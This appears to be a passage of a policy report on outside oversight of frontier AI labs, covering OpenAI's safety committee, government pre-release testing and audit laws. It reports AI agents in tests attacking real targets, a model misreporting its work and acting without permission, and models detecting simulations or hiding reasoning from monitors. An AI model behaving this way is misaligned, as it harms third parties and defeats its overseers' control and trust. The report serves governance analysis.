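Under the terms announced so far, METR can't halt a training run at Anthropic, and none of OpenAI's four assessors can delay a release. Amodei wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and wants outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he did not say that companies must wait for the evaluators to agree before proceeding.

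METR's leverage at Anthropic comes mostly from publicity, and is stronger now that the company no longer has a veto. If METR's team thought a model was too dangerous to release, it could tell the company's leaders and then say so publicly. It could also resign, which would attract attention because Anthropic has emphasized METR's presence so heavily. Either might work, but publication takes time, and a model can do harm inside the company before the public has heard of it.

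The evaluators at OpenAI have less leverage. They work on particular questions, and some of that work will end within weeks. An evaluator could finish an excellent study of one training run while OpenAI decided to release a different model, and would have no formal role in that decision.

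## Committees with the power to stop a release

At OpenAI, a small group of directors called the Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release, which the evaluators now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic can't do. California and Delaware secured the committee's powers in written agreements with the company, and the committee has delayed releases at least twice. But its members work part-time and depend on OpenAI's managers for much of what they know about the models.

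### Who sits on the committee

Until September 2024, the committee could only make recommendations, and Sam Altman was a member. He then left, and the committee gained the power to delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's safety concerns, as Fortune (2024) reported. Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. According to OpenAI, the other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

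The committee's position became more secure in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the plan and attached conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. The company must sign a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security.
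- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the model out.
- The chair can't be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings, and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.

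The power to go beyond the thresholds is already relevant. OpenAI had intended to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the "critical" level of danger. Not For Private Gain points out that the company put GPT-6 Astra at that level for hacking before it had written down what safeguards such a model needs. A committee that could only enforce the framework would have had little basis for requiring safeguards for that model.

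Disputes over the California agreement go to a court in San Francisco. The nonprofit must give California notice before materially changing the committee's authority, though the memorandum doesn't require the state's approval. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that her office would monitor OpenAI every quarter and that she would sue if she had to.

Critics doubted that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice therefore required at least one more director to sit only on the nonprofit's board within a year (*AG Jennings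 completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

In September 2026, weeks before that deadline, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining the company's board too, but the foundation said he would only observe it, without a vote. He therefore appears to meet the states' condition.

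Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) until 2021, then founded a nonprofit in the field and tested advanced models for the US government. Few people are better qualified to question a safety briefing. But he kept his government post and had to withdraw from all model evaluations there, so the government lost some of the expertise that the committee gained.

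### How a decision reaches the committee

A release decision at OpenAI passes through several groups.

1. Safety teams test the model and its safeguards. About 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, according to Kolter's court testimony as reported by Lopatto and Field (2026).
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the results. It can recommend release, stronger protection or a delay.
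3. Senior managers decide. AiNews reports that OpenAI expects them to act on the group's advice, but the final decision is theirs.
4. The managers brief the committee on major releases. It can then ask for more evidence, require changes or hold the model back.

A problem may never reach the committee if someone earlier in the process thinks it is minor. On 27 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious agent activity to the cybersecurity test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed a server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests three days later. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this at the time. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation.

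The process also focuses on releases. The committee's approval right may cover internal tests like the one that led to the attack, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract or explained what it counts as a safety and security action.

There is also no public sign that the committee has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The nonprofit could get staff through the California agreement, which requires the company to lend it the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The obstacle is that most members of that board are also directors of the company.

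### Two delays and a shelved model

Much of the public evidence about the committee comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused its leaders of abandoning its charitable purpose. Several insiders had to testify. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury then sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

Kolter told the court that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", according to Field and Lopatto (2026). He added that its requests for more information had often held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority.

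This answers part of Weissman's criticism, since the committee has used its power. But the public doesn't know which models it delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed in the meantime. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has asked only for delays they could easily accept. There is no public case of the committee blocking a release that management still wanted to make, though one could have happened in private.

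The most visible decision to hold back a model came in late September 2026, when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal, the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing long tasks without help, but less honest with users about what it had done. The model also went ahead with work without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when this might have been unsafe.

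In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company held the model back because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised limits and reporting its work accurately. Jain also described a trade-off with laziness, where a model stops too readily at obstacles, and said GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on that problem.

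CBS News and the reports relaying the Wall Street Journal and CNBC all attribute the decision to the company, and none mentions the committee. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes earlier delays to GPT-6 Astra and the decision to clear it for release, doesn't mention the committee either. The simplest explanation is that managers shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on the advice of their safety staff. But Kolter's testimony shows that the committee can delay a model just by asking questions, so it may have played a part even though the announcement doesn't mention it.

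Whoever made the decision, OpenAI gave up something of value. It announced that it was scrapping the release a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. But the loss was limited. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the previous week, and others were on the way. Holding back a flagship model while rivals were taking its customers would be much harder.

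### The joint board with Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India through its search engine, Bing, before the board had reviewed it.

Rosie Campbell, who left OpenAI after it disbanded her team, described the episode at the Musk trial, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026). She didn't think the model was very dangerous, but she thought OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents" while the stakes were low, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

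When Daniel Kokotajlo described the test to the New York Times in 2024, a Microsoft spokesman denied that the test had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The company later acknowledged that a small test had included results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that after the board found out, it did nothing to stop Microsoft from expanding its use of the model.

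Microsoft had a copy of the model, the computers to run it and a search engine with many users, so it could start the test without any action by OpenAI. The joint board could object only if someone told it about the test. A rule requiring the board's approval before OpenAI handed over a new model would have been harder to bypass, even by accident.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors used the greatest power a board has and dismissed Altman as chief executive, but they lost the dispute that followed. They said he had not been consistently candid with them. One of the four, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, later testified that he had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

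Nobody seriously disputed the board's legal authority. But within days, nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The fourth, D'Angelo, now sits on the Safety and Security Committee.

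One explanation is that the board never had as much power as its legal documents suggested. Employees were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale at risk. Investors wanted him back. The company's main asset was its employees, who could resign, and Microsoft could have hired most of them. AI Productivity concludes that a board unable to remove its chief executive isn't really governing.

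Another explanation is that the directors handled the dismissal badly. They told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement and gave employees no example of what Altman had concealed. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, later testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth. Such evidence might have persuaded some employees, though Murati herself signed the letter demanding his return. Employees who heard only a vague accusation had little reason to side with four directors against a successful leader.

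A third explanation, from Altman's supporters, is that the board was wrong and the staff corrected its mistake. According to OpenAI's summary, a law firm the company hired to review the episode concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary also says the firm found that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. Two former directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, have described safety as a larger concern. In depositions covered by Courthouse News, they said they had raised problems with OpenAI's safety processes. Toner had said in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about those processes on several occasions.

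The first two explanations fit together. People will be reluctant to believe an accusation against someone who is making them rich, and the directors' silence made the accusation against Altman easy to dismiss. The public evidence doesn't settle whether the directors were right about him.

Delaying a model is also a much smaller step than dismissing a popular chief executive. Employees probably wouldn't threaten to resign over a three-week delay, which may be why Kolter has met no resistance. An indefinite halt to OpenAI's best model, shortly before the company went public, might provoke a reaction more like the one in 2023. A committee considering such a halt would need reasons it could show staff on the first day.

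### An auditor who reports to the board

Both the 2023 board and the current committee had to rely on managers for information about those managers' own decisions. Banks and large public companies deal with this partly through internal audit, a team inside the organisation that checks its controls and reports directly to the board. Jonas Schuett was among the first to propose internal audit for AI developers. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out how it might operate.

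The head of audit first identifies the organisation's most serious risks and proposes a plan of work, which the board approves. The auditors then examine whether the relevant controls work, using interviews, incident records, computer logs and code where necessary, and report what they find to the board. They can look at three levels of control:

- At the model level, they check tests of dangerous abilities and the filters meant to block harmful requests.
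- At the system level, they check the surrounding protections, such as monitoring and controls on who can use an unreleased model.
- At the governance level, they check how the company approves releases, passes warnings upwards and allows exceptions to its rules.

Gomez and colleagues consider model audits the most direct way to examine dangerous abilities, but also the most expensive, the most disruptive and the quickest to go out of date. Governance audits are cheaper and stay useful for longer. They would also suit OpenAI, whose safety teams already test the models but whose committee has no obvious way to learn which warnings it never received.

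At OpenAI, an auditor could sample past incidents, including the warning of 27 June, and find out when employees first noticed each one, whom they told and when the committee heard. An auditor could also compare the list of approvals with records of where a model had run. At Microsoft, this comparison might have revealed the test in India. In the first section's model, such audits would raise *d*, the chance that the reviewer sees the problem, for a committee that already has the authority to act.

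Audits would be difficult to time. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major new models appear about every 110 days, so a company that audited its release process once a year could release three models between audits. They suggest more frequent or even continuous checks for the risks that change fastest, but those would take up more of the safety teams' time.

Independence is the larger worry, because the auditors work for the company they examine. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining an in-house head of audit with outside specialists. Schuett warned that real independence may be hard to preserve in a fast-moving company led by its founders. The board would at least need to control the head auditor's hiring, pay and dismissal, and protect employees who answer the auditor's questions. Some OpenAI staff might want that protection in writing after the company fired three safety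 researchers in October 2026. Two of the three said the company had objected to their contact with outside reviewers.

### Whether insiders should hold this power

A committee of directors can act on the day it learns of a danger, without first persuading managers or publishing a report. Directors can also see trade secrets that a company would not show to a reviewer who works with its rivals.

The committee's decisions are also easier to enforce than METR's advice. If OpenAI released a model that the committee had halted, California could take the company to court, while nobody has a comparable way to make Anthropic follow METR's advice. But the attorneys general would find it much harder to challenge the committee for being too lenient if it had seen the evidence.

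The main danger is that committee members will be too lenient, because they also help govern the business they may have to interrupt. Not For Private Gain notes that two directors who joined both boards in July 2026 run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. The duty to consider only the mission is supposed to keep such interests out of safety decisions. That duty may help a conscientious director resist pressure from colleagues, but a court cannot easily tell whether a director approved a model because it was safe or because stopping it would have been expensive.

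Secrecy makes this harder to judge. The public learned of the committee's two formal delays only because Kolter had to testify. Outside reviewers who publish, by contrast, can build a record that others criticise. OpenAI could announce such delays afterwards, explaining why each happened and what change ended it, without revealing many trade secrets.

The committee could also receive the full findings of the outside evaluators, Apollo and METR, before managers redact them. The evaluators would then be reporting to people who can stop a release, and the committee would have information that didn't come from management. Its members could still approve the release, but they couldn't later claim that nobody had warned them about the problems the evaluators found.

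## Government testing before release

The directors who can stop a release at OpenAI also help govern the business that would lose money from the delay. Government testers have no such stake in a launch, and they can use secret intelligence that a nonprofit would not see. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both test some models before release. But they need developers' consent, and neither has legal powers over developers like those of the European Commission. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a further review, also voluntary on paper, of up to 30 days for models with advanced hacking abilities.

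### How the institutes get the models

AISI was testing models before release by February 2024. Its publications list records voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The list also includes work on attacking developers' internal monitoring systems, similar to what METR did. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's main subjects are cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of human behaviour.

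CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that in May 2026 those two companies renegotiated their terms and Google, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. The new agreements allow testing in classified settings. Developers also give CAISI versions of their models with weakened safeguards, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Testing only the finished product may mostly show how good its filters are, and an attacker who gets past those filters will have access to the underlying model.

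AISI publishes much of what it finds, but CAISI may now publish less. The policy consultant De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that, days after Trump's June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on its assessments. But in July, AISI posted the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

A bad test result doesn't oblige the developer to do anything. In the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British minister described AISI's work as finding vulnerabilities with developers and fixing them before a model is in wide use. According to the same document, AISI's report on AI trends is not meant to recommend policy. The cooperation may well have helped improve safeguards. AISI's testers once needed only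 minutes to find a general way around a model's safety rules, but they needed several hours for a later generation of models. However, developers had their own reasons to improve, and AISI could still get past the safeguards of every system it tested.

### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, with the filters that normally block hacking switched off. It gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulation with no access to real systems, and watched whether the model attacked targets outside the exercise. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

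OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, summarizes AISI's findings but gives lower figures. Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions left it unclear whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they were more explicit. AISI was still running follow-up experiments then, so the later figure may come from a different version of the test.

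The same document opens with OpenAI's claim that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The company had good evidence for this. In a test it built after the Hugging Face attack, Sol went after a planted decoy in 55% of the hardest cases, while Astra never did. AISI's test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results can be right, because a model may learn to resist one kind of shortcut without learning to resist others. A reader who saw only OpenAI's own tests would have been overconfident.

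In AISI's test, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had worked out that the targets were fake, the test would be much weaker evidence about how it would behave with real targets.

AISI also looked at whether people could monitor the model's reasoning. Without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, while Sol could solve only those that would take a person under four minutes. Astra was also much better at controlling the reasoning it did write. These abilities could help a model hide its intentions, but AISI had limited time and could not complete the tests of Astra working as an agent, so it made no claim about whether Astra could evade monitoring. Apollo Research had three days to test the same model for deception.

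AISI's own report on the attacks came out on 28 September, 25 days after the release. Customers could read the main findings on the day of release, but only in a document OpenAI had written.

It is unclear whether any safeguard changed because of AISI. OpenAI launched Astra with several new protections, including monitoring for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use the model with tools. But OpenAI attributes its stricter internal controls to the Hugging Face attack, and says its internal use of Astra shaped the protections for customers. AISI's results may have added to the pressure on OpenAI, but they may equally have arrived after it had made its decisions.

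### Warning everyone else

A government can also act on a finding without persuading the developer. In December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest hacking test so far, a simulated company network that took five months to build. AISI had predicted that no model released that year would succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The original GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it finished.

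Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by advising organisations to disconnect systems that don't need the internet, take old ones offline and fix weaknesses within hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that the centre also warned against reading too much into the result, because AISI had tested the models without their safeguards and the network was not a perfect copy of a real one.

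This advice is useful even if OpenAI changes nothing, and few private reviewers could get so many organisations to listen. But it came late. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported that when AISI published, GPT-6.2 Astra had been out for two weeks and the original Astra for about three months. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and the public one had tighter safeguards. That may be true, but defenders could have used the warning before the launch.

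### Trump's 30-day review

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave agencies 60 days to design a way for developers to show the government their models early. A May draft allowed up to 90 days of access, and some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has a thin legal basis, because it relies on the president's general authority and cites no statute for the review. A president can direct federal agencies on that authority but needs a statute to impose a new duty on private companies. In line with that limit, the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

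The order applies to particular models, whichever company makes them. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone build a biological weapon would apparently fall outside the order, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) suggested that the new review might build on CAISI's existing work.

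Under the order, the government can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give it to "other trusted partners", organisations that get early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, among other purposes. The developer chooses that date. The order doesn't limit how long the partners may then have the model before the public does. It also sets no minimum for the government's early access, so a developer that hands over its model a week before the partners get it has still taken part.

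The order also has no rule for a review that is unfinished when the time runs out. The developer can legally go ahead with the release, because it never needed permission. The order doesn't provide for extensions, but an official can always ask for more time.

The detailed framework may fill some of these gaps. Stanciuc reported on 4 August that the White House had completed it (*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026), but five weeks later it was still unpublished, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

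### GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 when the government had issued an order but agencies were still working on the framework. De Mooy describes a two-week "gated rollout", in which the model went first to a limited group. By early August roughly 100 organisations were on the approved list, and nobody had published the criteria for joining it. She thinks the process had no legal basis beyond government pressure, and that developers probably decided resisting would be worse for them than complying.

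De Mooy also argues that the case left undefined when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, and what happens when it ends. She writes as a critic, and her account doesn't include the testers' findings or the date the government received GPT-5.6, so it can't show whether the government stayed within 30 days.

The two weeks would not have counted towards the order's limit anyway, because selected organisations already had the model by then. A developer could follow the order, give the government the full 30 days, and then spend 14 more on a gated rollout, so that the public waits 44 days.

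In the same period, an export control order shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days, according to De Mooy. Unlike the voluntary review, export controls are binding. De Mooy includes the shutdown in her account of how the informal process worked, but she doesn't identify the agency responsible or say that a government test prompted it. Even so, a company that has seen this happen to a rival may not feel free to refuse a review.

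### Whether governments make good reviewers

A government institute doesn't depend on developers' fees and would survive if a developer stopped cooperating, so it is more independent than Accenture and probably more than METR. AISI still needs developers to keep sharing unreleased models, which gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. But a developer would look worse shutting out a government than declining to invite a nonprofit back.

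Governments also know things that private reviewers don't. When AISI built its harder hacking tests, it consulted the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's electronic intelligence agency. Officials with security clearance can compare a model's abilities with those of real attackers and study details too dangerous to publish.

However, a government has its own interests. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were still running when CAISI announced its new agreements in May. CAISI had also just lost its director, Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Burns had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, and had given up his Anthropic shares to take the post. Tom's Hardware relays a report that White House officials were still worried about his ties to Anthropic. If the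 government restricted an Anthropic model or quickly cleared a rival's, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the decision was about security or politics.

Burns's departure also shows how hard it is to staff these institutes. People who understand the most advanced models have usually worked for the companies that build them, so a government that distrusts such ties has few candidates left. CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, which probably makes recruiting harder.

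Even a well-staffed institute can lose control of its own tests. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in a routine cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It had tightened its security by 1 October and said more work remained. Its disclosure and technical report on the incident let others learn from the mistake. If a secret American review had a similar accident, the public might never hear of it.

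De Mooy accepts that the government should keep some test methods secret, but thinks it could publish the categories of ability that trigger a review. The American government has long done this with encryption exports, giving companies a public threshold, measured in bits, while keeping its assessment methods classified. For AI, the obvious public threshold is the computing power used in training, which a developer knows in advance. This measure is crude because developers can stay just below the threshold or add dangerous abilities later with a little extra training. De Mooy would use it only as a first screen, followed by tests of what the model can do.

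She also points out that reviewers look at one model at a time, while many of the risks come from agents working together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face.

### What should happen when time runs out

De Mooy wants a maximum length for each review and "a default to release at expiration". To hold a model back after that, officials would have to name the law that allowed it and state their reasons. The alternative is to keep a model off the market until reviewers approve it, as a nuclear plant stays shut until the regulator lets it restart.

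When the government has too few testers, the choice between release by default and delay by default mostly decides whether the public suffers or developers and their customers do. Suppose, to use invented figures, an agency can properly test one model a month and developers submit 18 a year. With release by default, six models a year go out without a full test. With delay by default, six models are still waiting at the end of the first year, and the next developer in line waits about six months for its test to begin.

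Delay by default gives developers a strong reason to cooperate, since a missing document holds up their own launch. But it also lets an official block a company by doing nothing, without giving a reason that a court could examine, which is a serious objection given the government's dispute with Anthropic. Release by default instead lets a developer stall by handing over a model late, answering questions slowly and waiting for the deadline. One way to limit this would be to start the review period only when the reviewers have the final model and everything else on a published list, and to pause it while they wait for answers.

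De Mooy would also require each review to end in one of five ways:

- The developer may release the model.
- The developer may release it on stated conditions.
- Only a limited group may use it.
- The developer must wait for a fixed period while reviewers gather more evidence.
- The government restricts the model under a law that it names.

The government would have to explain its choice in writing, with reference to published standards, and the developer could appeal to a different authority. The fourth outcome makes release by default less risky, because reviewers who find something alarming on day 29 can get more time, though not unlimited time. But Trump's order does not give the government the legal power to impose that outcome on an unwilling developer.

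She wants the public to get yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the government decided. She also wants the public to be told promptly about any restriction. Reviewers who failed to report would have to tell Congress or an inspector general.

Written decisions would also show what effect a test had. Given AISI's results on Astra, a reviewer might have allowed release on the condition that OpenAI monitor outside customers, as OpenAI in fact did. OpenAI might have done so anyway, but a written decision would have shown the public whether the government had required it.

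## Laws and standards for outside audits

Trump's order left developers free to refuse the government's tests, but a legislature can make outside review compulsory. New York City was the first place in the world to do this for commercial AI tools, when it required employers to have their hiring software audited for bias. That rule has been in force since July 2023, long enough to show how an audit law can go wrong. Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers from 2028, and California has passed two laws on who may call themselves an AI auditor.

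### New York City's hiring law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers employers that use software to screen job applicants or candidates for promotion. They must have an independent auditor conduct a yearly "bias audit", which includes testing whether the tool disadvantages people of a particular sex, race or ethnicity. They must then post a summary of the results on their websites and tell applicants in the city that they use the tool.

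The main figure in these audits is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group selected most often. If a tool passed 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.7. An old rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to look for discrimination. But Local Law 144 only requires employers to publish the ratio, so it doesn't stop them from using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, though other discrimination laws still apply.

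For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the audits in autumn 2023 as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

Some of these 95% of employers may not have broken the law. Under the city's rules, the law applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. Each employer decides for itself whether it does any of these things. If two companies use identical software, one can avoid the audit by saying that its recruiters give more weight to the interview. Other employers may have had no such software, or may have put the audit where the students couldn't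 find it. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell lawbreakers from companies that the law doesn't cover. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. In the first section's model, the employers set *s*, the chance that a problem falls within the review's scope.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves and colleagues, said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues couldn't prove that employers were hiding bad results, but they learned of one employer that had taken down a report with low ratios before their search began.

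Employers had a financial reason to hide their audits. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, and a published audit with a low ratio would give the plaintiff evidence, so a company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to risk the fine.

More audits appeared later, but still very few for a city with so many large employers. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected every audit report they knew of by early November 2024 and found 44.

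The city did little to find the missing audits. It assigned enforcement to its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, whose commissioner told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department relied on complaints and received few.

New York's state comptroller, who audits public bodies, found one likely reason. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff called the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the department. They also rechecked 32 companies whose published audits the department had reviewed, and found at least 17 possible problems where the department had found one. The department had not followed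 its own written procedure or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to follow most of the comptroller's recommendations.

The law may have changed some behaviour anyway. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Nobody knows whether its human recruiters were fairer than the tools.

### What Illinois will require

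In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of companies that build the most advanced AI models. The law, SB 315, applies to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

A company can't easily argue that it falls below those two thresholds, but New York's employers could argue their way out of a rule based on how much weight their recruiters gave to software. From January 2027, developers above both thresholds must also register with Illinois, which will publish a list of those that have registered, so anyone can ask why a well-known developer is missing.

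From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. The framework must cover ten subjects, including dangerous-capability thresholds, the security of unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. That last subject matters because the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing.

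The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but it can't make the pay depend on the result, and neither company may have a financial interest in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would disqualify Accenture as Anthropic's auditor. The larger weakness is that an auditor can still hope to be hired again the next year, as the factories' auditors in Gujarat could.

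Auditors get better access than most outside reviewers have had. The developer must show them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it published with redactions, so every auditor could compare the public and private versions, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. The developer may require auditors to read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Those limits protect secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a disputed finding later.

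The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any serious departures. The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, explain how the auditor did the work, and disclose conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

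The officials who decide whether to sue may therefore see less than the auditor did. They can ask for access to the report, but the developer may redact that version too, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why. A lawsuit might let the attorney general demand more, but he would first need enough evidence to bring one.

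A bad report carries no automatic penalty, and neither the auditor nor the state can use it to stop a release. But a developer that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The largest developers would hardly notice a fine that size, and would probably care more about customers reading that an auditor had found them out of compliance.

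The act also protects safety staff from retaliation if they report serious dangers to state or federal officials or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to outside auditors. An employee fired over contact with an auditor might have to rely on other whistleblower laws. Lawmakers could fix this by extending the act's protection to reports made to auditors.

The developers had some influence on the law's text. The Daily Herald reports that lawmakers responded to concerns from Anthropic, Republican senators and others by clarifying auditors' qualifications and the protection of confidential information. They also delayed the law by a year and made clear that private citizens can't sue under it.

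### California, New York State and Europe

California has taken the opposite approach to Illinois by regulating auditors before it requires anyone to hire one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026.

SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy (2026), requires a state agency to decide by 2028 how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization", a designation for those with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider applicants' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It can suspend or remove an organisation for misleading reports, weak cybersecurity or poor record-keeping. Developers don't have to use designated organisations. These organisations may charge the companies they assess market rates, but must report changes in their funding that affect their independence.

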